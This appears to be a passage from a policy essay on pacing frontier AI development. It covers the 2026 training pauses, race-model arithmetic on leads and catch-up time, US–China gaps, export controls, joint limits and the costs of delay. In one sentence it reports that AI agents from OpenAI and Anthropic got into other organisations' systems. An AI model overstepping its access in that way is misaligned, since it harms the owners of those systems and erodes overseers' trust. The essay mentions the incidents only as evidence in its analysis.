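The pauses count against the bleakest result in the race models, in which equally capable teams take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays even though their rivals were close and had not agreed to do the same. They may have judged that the danger to themselves outweighed the lost time, which in Fudenberg and Koh's terms would mean the hazard was high enough to make slowing down worthwhile even if a rival kept racing.

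This doesn't show that either company would accept a delay of a year, or any delay that let a rival overtake it. The danger was also unusually visible. Both companies had incidents within weeks of each other, so each could see why the other might slow down. If only one company suspected a hidden flaw in its models, it would face a harder decision, because its rivals would have no reason of their own to wait.

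The companies also could not easily see what their rivals were doing. Anthropic did not disclose its pauses publicly until August 31, when most of the training had already resumed. OpenAI disclosed on October 23 that it had restarted training on October 1. A rival that had matched OpenAI's pause and waited for public news that OpenAI had resumed would have stayed paused three weeks longer than OpenAI did. Altman and Brockman said they had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

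Both companies have since sought a firmer arrangement. On August 31, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. A company might want such a mechanism partly to slow its competitors, but it would also let the company hold back for longer without having to guess what they were doing.

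## How a lead over rivals turns into usable time

Until developers have such a mechanism, each can hold back only for as long as its rivals need to catch up. A lead therefore gives the leader time for safety work. It also lowers competitive pressure, because the leader can use some of the lead to develop more slowly and safely and still be in front. The time available for this is the catch-up time, which can be much longer than the lead and is sometimes shorter.

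### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

If the leader stops when a rival is six months behind, the rival may need more than six months to catch up, because some of its progress comes from diffusion and a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They train on the outputs of US models and adopt methods that US companies have already proved. They also buy specialised training data months later, when it costs far less.

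Gan describes the rival's monthly progress as the sum of two parts:

rival's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the progress from the rival's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the second part shrinks with it. Near the end the rival has to rely almost entirely on its own research. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

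T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A rival that had been keeping pace until then was G/(a + δG) months behind. Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, the ratio of usable time to lead is 1. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the rival's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader about twelve months.

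Gan used this relation in reverse, calculating diffusion's share of the rival's progress from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lead and the catch-up time between countries. If catching up takes a year, that share must be 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for a six-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, the share for a six-month lead is 81 percent. Nobody has measured this share, so it can't serve as evidence that catching up takes a year.

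The scenario also implies that the rival's own research is very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. Gan tries stronger rivals that are also six months behind and start at the same speed, but copy less and do more of their own research. The middle column below converts their research strength into compute, using Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

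| Share of the rival's initial progress from diffusion | Compute behind its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

The last rival is an exception to the equal starting speed. It has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, and it catches up in less time than its lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress.

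For China, the second row may be more realistic than the first. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which would put the Chinese companies at about 6 percent of the US level. If the Chinese companies use their chips as well as US companies do, the leader has roughly nine months instead of twelve.

Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP also estimated that a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. IFP had little evidence for the second figure, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published. ChinaTalk suspects that copying of all kinds shortens the lead somewhat more, while several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. The effect of distillation may also be shrinking. Anthropic says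 early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's equations, the rival never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the rival does through its own research. In the main scenario, the leader can do this by using only about 0.9 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But takeoff would then last almost four years, and the gap would shrink until the leader had practically no time to respond to a surprise. If the leader used 0.5 percent, the rival would overtake it after about 20 months.

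A leader that loses first place can regain it. Gan considers a leader that waits three years while its rival develops at full speed. The rival passes it, but the leader's compute grows 64-fold during the wait, so it then gets through all of takeoff in 3.6 months and finishes first, in month 39.6. This is an extreme form of compute overhang, and a leader that counted on it would give up most of the caution it had waited for. The rival could also use its advantage while it was ahead.

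### How large the leads are

The best-known measurements compare the United States with China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single Capabilities Index. US companies have made every frontier model on the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released models. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

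More recent comparisons show a similar lag and signs that it is growing. An Epoch AI report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months because Chinese companies are losing access to rented US chips and to the outputs of US models.

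The US can lead China by half a year even when their models' scores are nearly equal. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap in scores at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about 8 points, which is only 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score of about 152.

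All these figures depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the US lead because US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would make the public lead look smaller in the same way.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026 they have lagged closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lead over open models matters for a different reason. A newcomer with enough chips can start from the best open model instead of from nothing, so a closed developer that stops also has to consider companies that don't yet compete at the frontier. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two leads partly measure the same thing.

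The four-month lag comes with an average gap of 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at the trend rate. The figures can differ this much because progress on the index comes in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a laggard's score rarely matches an earlier frontier model's exactly. Analysts can count from the next model above or the next one below, but one choice overstates the lag and the other understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' scores. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by a few months about the same models.

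Between the leading US companies, an error of that size can exceed the lead itself. Amodei, himself a competitor, judged in November that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and benchmarks can hardly give a better estimate. In spring 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, and sixteen days later OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1. The difference equals about two months of progress, but Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Gemini ran from 142.6 to 147.3, which equals four months. OpenAI could not have told from these scores how many weeks it could wait without losing its lead, or even been sure that it was ahead.

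None of these measurements shows how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stopped. We could observe that only if a leader stopped for many months while a rival kept going, and no frontier company has stopped for that long. Anyone who plans to use up a lead has to infer the time available from the size of the lead and from guesses about how fast the leader's advances spread to rivals.

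### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A government that accepts the estimate of twelve months might want to promise that the danger never exceeds a fixed level and that no advance comes so late that a foreign rival gets there first. Gan asks whether it can keep both promises. The scenario allows up to twelve months of delay at every level of capability and caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

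The final model of the takeoff period is the hardest to keep under this ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the yield Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies devote all their compute to safety, so reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months.

Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The research takes about 17 months, so it fits. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its two promises. It can keep both only if research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

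Even that is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for developing the final model and ignores step hazard. Gan works out a schedule companies could follow, called learn-then-replay. For a year they put all their compute into safety research. They then follow the full-speed development path a year late, using an eighth of their compute, and keep the rest on safety research. This schedule keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a schedule that works nor rules one out.

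At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for the first thirty months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small only because services become much more valuable after takeoff. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler schedule would fulfill both promises with a loss of 4.1 percent.

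A shorter lead makes the promises much harder to keep. The table applies Gan's equations to other deadlines, keeping the ceiling the same. Gan assumes a productivity of 1.

| Delay the lead allows | Minimum productivity for any schedule | Productivity that learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 9 months | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

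One US company might plausibly lead another by three months, and with that lead learn-then-replay fails even at the productivity Gan assumes. One company could hardly follow such a schedule alone. It would have the twelve months only if other US companies slowed down too, so that its nearest unrestrained rival was abroad.

The inputs are the same judgments as in the rest of Gan's scenario, and different ones would change the answer substantially. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and everything else, including the ceiling, stayed the same, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling, and researchers would need only ten and a half months. But if half of their early knowledge lost its value as models improved, learn-then-replay would require research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

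A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also still allow a high total risk. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 a month for thirty months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay results in a much lower total risk because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that cares about the total risk would do better to limit the cumulative hazard.

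### Whether leaders would spend a lead on safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Real companies have shown some willingness to do this. The delays of 2026 lasted from eleven days to at least six weeks, a noticeable part of a few months' lead, but they mostly followed serious incidents. A lead also brings in customers and revenue, so a company that uses it up gives up some of that business even if no rival passes it.

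Uncertainty about the size of the lead is another obstacle. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have a similar one. When the estimate of a two-month lead could be off by more than two months, a company will seldom have such evidence, and it can honestly conclude that the promise doesn't apply.

Governments may be no more willing to use a lead to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States should first widen its lead over China and would then be more comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying China was catching up, citing its electricity, engineers or data. Qian argues that none of these would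 let China overtake during a slowdown. Abundant electricity, for example, can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

A few conversations are weak evidence about a whole government, but one prominent official reasoned much as Qian describes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, who put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The AI Futures Project starts from a similar lead but treats it as time to spend on safety. If officials see any lead as too small, measures that lengthen it won't produce restraint by themselves.

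A leader that doesn't use its lead now may be saving it for later. Stein-Perlman argues in *Slowing AI* that preserving lead time also makes it easier for leading companies to coordinate. By Gan's figures, the lead shrinks little while it is saved. If leader and rival both develop at full speed, the rival's catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9. Waiting too long is dangerous, though, because a pause near the end of takeoff can raise the risk. Outsiders also can't easily tell a company that is saving its lead from one that never intends to use it.

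A government could make the decision instead of the companies. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the legal limit on risk at the level the United States could reach alone, assuming China doesn't regulate adequately. The government would loosen the limit if China sped up, and could reciprocate if China adopted similar rules. Regulators would then have to estimate for themselves how long the rival would need to catch up. If they overestimated, the rival could overtake, and if they underestimated, companies would lose months they could have used for safety research.

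## Where slowing down and easing the race conflict

When a government limits how much risk its companies take, they lose some of their lead, which increases competitive pressure. Other ways of buying time can have the same effect, and some ways of easing the race speed up development. The two goals conflict least when all developers slow down together and most when only the leader does.

### Limits that hold back only the leaders

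A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size lets followers catch up with the leader, so several companies may be at the threshold when the ban ends. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two evenly matched leaders who know each other's capabilities take no precautions at all, so the ban could delay dangerous AI by some months but make the race that follows more dangerous. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers more expensive compute or less diffusion, which preserve the lead.

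A forum post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, also finds six-month pauses in training unattractive on their own. It proposes capping the total compute a company may use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. The cap still falls hardest on the leader, but how much of its lead it loses depends on the followers' compute. Suppose a leader has 16 times a rival's research compute, the ratio IFP estimated for the top US and Chinese companies' AI compute, and the cap cuts the leader's compute to a quarter. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the leader's research slows by half but is still twice as fast as the rival's. If one US company had four times another's compute, the same cut would eliminate its advantage.

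Giving up part of a lead could also help get an agreement. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that a delay of a few weeks would matter little to Chinese companies, because they are already much further behind than that, and that they might agree more readily if the terms still let them catch up. The post compares this to SALT, the US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The leader would give up the same months under a ban that only it obeyed, but a deal would also slow its rival.

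A country that slows its own AI developers may also lose its lead over other countries. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists what decides whether US rules would have this effect: whether other countries adopt the rules, whether companies can escape them by moving abroad, how many chips foreign developers can get, and how much those developers learn from US research. Some rules don't reduce the lead, such as those that clarify liability or help companies report incidents. Rules that only require what the leading companies already do don't reduce it either, but they add little safety.

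Stein-Perlman guessed that the US government should avoid slowing its leading companies much. He said he might change his mind if foreign developers were further behind than he believed, or if the leading companies were less safe. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems, which makes these companies look less safe than they did in 2023. But his advice depends on how they compare with foreign rivals, and the incidents provide no evidence about those rivals.

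If US companies lose their lead, an authoritarian government may gain it and could use AI to achieve lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and thinks people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off between slowing down and keeping that lead. An agreement could in principle preserve every country's current position, but he expects that many efforts at restraint would shrink or eliminate the democracies' lead, either because they regulate alone or because joint restraint gives others time to catch up.

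### Newcomers during a long delay

Delay also gives new competitors time to arrive, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, if the leaders stopped, a developer with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A one-year pause would let developers with at least 35 percent of the leaders' compute catch up. That threshold ranges from 19 to 55 percent across the confidence interval.

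More competitors can undo much of the delay's benefit. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to four can raise the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

The arithmetic probably overstates how fast newcomers would arrive. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and less compute is available for experiments, although AI that automates research could speed up their progress. Regulators could also lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, so that it restricts newcomers too. Newcomers are a small problem for a pause of a few months but a large one for a pause of several years.

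### Whether careful developers should stay at the frontier

One objection Grace collected is that criticism from people concerned about safety mostly holds back the most careful companies. It might also lose the critics the goodwill that helps them get safety taken seriously inside the companies.

The same reasoning supports racing by a safety-minded developer. A developer at the frontier can study the newest models, show that stricter safeguards are workable and influence the rules. It can also hold back later, when restraint matters most. A careful company that slows down years earlier may gain the field a little time but then have no say over how others build the dangerous systems.

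Carlsmith gives reasons for leaving the race anyway. A company may think continuing is too risky, or that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else will. It may want to slightly reduce the pressure on others, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. After leaving, it can still do safety research and share it, probably with more of its resources than before. But the companies that stay in the race still pose the risks it wanted to avoid.

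The main objection to staying in the race is that another strong competitor speeds up everyone, because its rivals have more reason to hurry and can copy its advances. Habryka made a similar complaint about people who joined AI companies to gain influence.

How much acceleration would cancel the benefit of having a careful company in the race? Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 points lower if that company builds superintelligence first than if a competitor does, the same difference as between the two countries in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Suppose also that the careful company has a one in four chance of being first. Its presence then lowers the risk by 2.5 points on average. In Gan's scenario, losing a month of research at the start of takeoff raises the risk from 75 to about 78 percent, which is enough to cancel the benefit. Months before takeoff matter less. If losing one of them raises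 the risk by a fifth to a tenth as much, the careful company could bring takeoff forward by about four and a half to nine months before it did more harm than good.

These numbers come from two separate illustrations, and the 10-point difference is an assumption. But they show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to work at a frontier company. Someone who thinks the careful company is only 2 points safer than its rivals should object if its presence speeds up the field by even a month or two before takeoff. The case for staying is much stronger if the company persuades its competitors to adopt its safeguards, because their systems then become safer too.

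### Building a lead in order to spend it

A company or country that plans to use a lead for safety work may first want a longer one. Carlsmith points out that if everyone follows this plan, they all race in the hope of slowing down later, and nobody gets far ahead.

Even a single developer's sprint is partly self-defeating, because rivals copy what it achieves. Gan's formula for a rival that learns from the leader can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose the rival is six months behind and keeping pace, diffusion supplies 80 percent of its progress, and its own research stays constant. If the leader works 25 percent faster for a year, dangerous capabilities come three months closer. The rival also speeds up, so the gap grows by only about 1.5 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If the leader then stopped, the rival would need 13.4 months to catch up instead of 12.1. The leader's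 gain, 1.36 months before rounding, is less than half of the three months that everyone loses.

That could still be a good trade if late months are worth much more than early ones. If a late month is worth five early ones, the sprint is worthwhile only if the leader is at least 44 percent likely to spend the extra time on safety. If it is worth ten, 22 percent is enough. The plan is more attractive if the rival copies nothing, because the leader then gains the full three months. Better security against theft and distillation also lengthens the lead, without requiring the leader to speed up.

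A developer that sprints to gain a lead speeds up the field at once, but only plans to slow down later. When that time comes, it will again face rivals, investors and officials who think every month counts.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls slow a foreign rival without speeding up the leader. A rival with fewer chips does less research of its own, so it takes longer to catch up if the leader stops. But a government that can't buy the best chips may trust the other side less. Its companies also have more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which gives those chipmakers revenue and experience.

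The evidence that compute restrictions lengthen the US lead is fairly good. IFP estimates how many months of lead a compute advantage provides, and Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow, partly because Chinese companies will lack rented US chips. However, both describe the effect of having less compute, and US companies would probably have more compute than Chinese companies even without export controls.

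It is less clear whether the controls harden the rivalry. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up some kind of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Washington was then divided over which advanced technology to sell to China, so the two governments planned to talk despite the dispute over technology. But Bessent had an interest in crediting American strength, and China may have had its own reasons to take part. Agreeing to discuss safety is also a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

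The effect on Chinese chip-making is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without the controls. Chinese developers were expected to fall further behind without rented US chips, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet a good substitute in 2026.

Even very fast growth in Chinese production would take years to close the gap. If US companies' compute doubles every six months and Chinese companies' compute doubles every four months, a sixteenfold gap closes in four years. Chinese compute would have to double about every 3.3 months to close it within thirty months, which is enough time for a full-speed takeoff plus a year's delay. China's domestic chip-making is therefore a weak objection to using export controls to support a delay of a year or two, but a stronger objection if the delay is meant to last a decade.

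Controls that lengthen the lead now could also make a joint slowdown harder later. Carlsmith considers compute a promising basis for restraint because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If the controls helped China build a complete supply chain of its own, outsiders would find it harder to see or limit how much compute China had.

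Export controls give safety work more time only if the country ahead uses its lead to slow down. Officials who see any lead as too small are unlikely to do that.

### Delay and tension between states

A slowdown might raise tension between countries even if it left their positions unchanged. Two papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mostly from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the competition is dangerous because it already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable.

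Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that false beliefs can also be dangerous. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears the rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. James Fearon doubts that AGI would make such a first strike reliable, but a frightened government may not share his doubt.

Kreps's argument is a stronger objection to a secretive slowdown than to slowing down in general. However fast they develop AI, states can reduce the ambiguity by letting each other see what they are doing. A slow race in which nobody knows what the others have would combine the danger Kreps describes with some of the danger Brundage describes, since each government would still fear that a rival was secretly moving ahead.

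### One project instead of several

Merging the leading Western projects would remove the competition between them and some of the danger that adds up across developers. If each project ran a risk of catastrophe at the limit of 1 percent a month, the total risk over eighteen months would be about 16 percent with one project, instead of 42 percent with three companies. A single project would have one set of secrets to protect, and foreign governments would have one party to negotiate with.

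Some people also see a large Western lead as a way to get restraint from everyone else. Carlsmith discusses a 2024 proposal by Amodei for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, advance quickly and restrict its adversaries' access. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. Merging its companies would be one way for Amodei's coalition to advance quickly, though it wouldn't have to do so.

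That speed puts the two goals in conflict. If three equal companies pooled their compute and kept dividing it as before, capability research would have three times the compute it had at each company and, by Gan's assumption, would go about 73 percent faster. The merged project could instead keep the old pace with a third of that compute and use the rest for safety, but a government that created the project to beat China would probably not choose this. China might also respond by speeding up or trying to sabotage the project.

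Carlsmith worries most that merging AI projects into one could give its leaders, or the government behind them, power that no one else could check. He has the same concern about a country, even a democracy, that uses AI to gain overwhelming military superiority and then forces others to slow down. Merging would also leave humanity dependent on one group's approach to safety, with no rival project to expose its mistakes.

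Carlsmith doesn't think restraint within a country requires any of this. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers can compete under its rules. AI companies could likewise keep their secrets from each other and submit their safety arguments to a neutral body. But hostile countries would find such a body hard to staff, because each side would suspect the inspectors of passing its secrets to the other. He expects this to push international restraint towards a shared project or a dominant power.

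Power could also become concentrated without a merger, if one company or government won the race. A slowdown might help prevent that by giving people time to build checks on the winners. Carlsmith also mentions ways to make a central body safer, such as splitting oversight between independent organisations and giving its powers an expiry date. He leaves open whether restraint would make concentration of power more or less likely overall.

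At the national level, regulation seems better than a single project. A government could match the single project's lower risk by limiting each of three companies to a risk of a third of a percent a month. It would have to supervise three companies instead of one project, but no single group would control all the most capable systems.

### Measures that serve both goals

A limit that applies to everyone buys time without making any participant fall behind another. Developers have begun to ask for this. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that companies may have to pace development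 to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are. People risk little by making these requests while nobody is about to grant them, but the requests are consistent with Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which each developer would prefer to slow down if the others did too.

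Joint limits need a way to check compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China send human auditors into each other's leading AI companies. Most of these companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments, so auditors would have plenty to examine. Such inspections would reduce both the ambiguity that worries Kreps and the fear of secret cheating that makes firms race in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

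Inspections can also reduce the leader's advantage. Carlsmith warns that a country seeking approval for its next model may have to reveal how the model works. If the methods leaked to a rival's secret projects, the slowdown would have to end sooner. An agreement to stop is easier to check without leaks than an agreement on when to continue, because inspectors can confirm that nobody is running a forbidden experiment without judging whether a new design is safe.

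Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. Companies would have a reason to join because those outside could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel could reassure governments without slowing civilian development much, so it would do more to ease the race than to buy time. The cartel would also give its members power over everyone they left out.

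The table compares the main measures. "Time" means time for safety work before anyone builds the critical systems.

| Measure | Effect on time | Effect on competitive pressure | What the sign depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on the largest training runs | Gains a little | Raises it as followers draw level | Whether followers reach the limit before the ban ends |
| More expensive compute | Gains some | Changes it little | Whether all developers pay the higher price |
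| Less diffusion | Gains some, mostly by slowing followers | Lowers it for the leader | Whether the leader uses its longer lead to slow down |
| Careful developer leaves the race | Gains a little | Lowers it slightly | How much less careful the remaining developers are |
| Careful developer races | Loses some | Raises it | How much safer its systems are, and whether it holds back later |
| Export controls on chips | Gains some if the leader slows down | Lowers it for the leader, may raise it for the rival | How long the delay must last, and how fast the rival's chip-making grows |
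| Single Western project | Loses some if pooled compute goes to capabilities | Removes it at home, may raise it abroad | How the project divides its compute, and who controls it |
| Mutual inspections | No direct effect | Lower it | Whether inspectors leak the leader's methods |
| Joint limits on research compute | Gain the most | Lower it | Whether members can detect cheating and keep newcomers from overtaking them |

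## What delay costs

A limit on AI development postpones the benefits of advanced AI even if every developer obeys it, and some people will die before those benefits arrive. Other dangers to humanity continue during the wait. Whether a delay is worth these harms depends on how fast it lowers the risk from AI, and on whether future generations count or only people alive today do.

### Who pays for a delay

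About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, or roughly 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, a year's delay would deprive about that many people of the chance of a much longer life. Slow clinical trials would not change this much, because the delay would still push the cures back by a year.

The old and the sick lose the most from waiting, and the poor would lose less from a failed AI launch and gain more from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is shorter if we give extra weight to the worst-off. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries.

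Bostrom rejects the argument that the young should count for more because a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life. Giving the young more weight would favour a longer delay, since they have the most to lose from a failed launch. He disagrees partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

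Customers also lose services, for example 13 percent of five years' worth under Gan's learn-then-replay schedule. IFP lists slower economic growth and later scientific breakthroughs as other possible losses. The size of these losses depends on what the delay covers. If a government restricts only the automation of AI research, companies can still sell their existing models. IFP argues they could also move chips and staff to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. A ban on new data centres would hold back those applications too. Carlsmith thinks narrow or less autonomous systems might provide many of the benefits people want from superintelligence, but he suspects some advocates of this approach underestimate what it would give up.

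Finally, a delay leaves everyone exposed for longer to war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. Carlsmith puts the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, rounded up from an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom fears that the danger will grow just before superintelligence, when specialised systems could help people build bioweapons or make a major war more likely. In one of his scenarios, where the initial risk from AI is 20 percent, doubling the death rate during a pause shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

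### The value of one more year

A simple test compares these losses with the gain in safety. Let P be the probability of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, and P′ the probability if they wait a year. Let m be the share of future value that the year of waiting destroys, for instance because that share of people dies. If all the value comes after the launch, waiting pays when

(1 − m)(1 − P′) > 1 − P

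The right side is the chance that a launch now succeeds. The left side is the chance of getting through the year multiplied by the chance that a later launch succeeds. Rearranging shows that the year must lower P by more than

(1 − P) × m/(1 − m)

Suppose that P is 20 percent and m is 0.8 percent, roughly the world's yearly death rate. Dividing 1 − P (0.8) by 1 − m (0.992) gives 0.8065, so P′ must be below 19.35 percent. The year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.65 percentage points. If m is instead a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough.

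The table shows how many percentage points P must fall to make a year's wait worthwhile. The 2.5 percent column uses the death rate in Bostrom's model.

| Probability of catastrophe now | m = 2.5% | m = 0.8% | m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A high starting risk makes waiting easier to justify, because people lose little by postponing a launch that would probably fail. Gan's scenario passes the test easily, since a year's pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, or by 8 if research is only a quarter as productive.

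Waiting fails the test if research achieves almost nothing or if the risk is already low. When P is smaller than m, no amount of research can make a year's wait worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would gain less than the wait would lose. Someone who counts only living people and puts the risk at 0.5 percent should therefore oppose a year's delay. At a risk of 5 percent, the same person should accept the delay if the year's research removes more than about 15 percent of that risk.

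The test also shows when to stop waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs safety progress against the background risk of extinction. He was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting stops lowering the total risk once the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. If research removes only 2 percent a year, that point comes at about 5 percent.

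As long as the other dangers continued, a regulator who insisted on aviation's standard of one in a billion would therefore make humanity less safe overall. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, makes a similar criticism of advocates who demand formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among scientists before development resumes.

But the test can also overstate the harm of waiting, because it assumes that a successful launch ends the background danger. Carlsmith thinks the years after superintelligence could still be dangerous. Suppose a launch only halves the background risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year. Bostrom's formula allows for danger after the launch and counts the year of waiting as valuable in itself. By that formula, a year's delay at P = 20 percent would have to lower the risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

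### Whether only living people count

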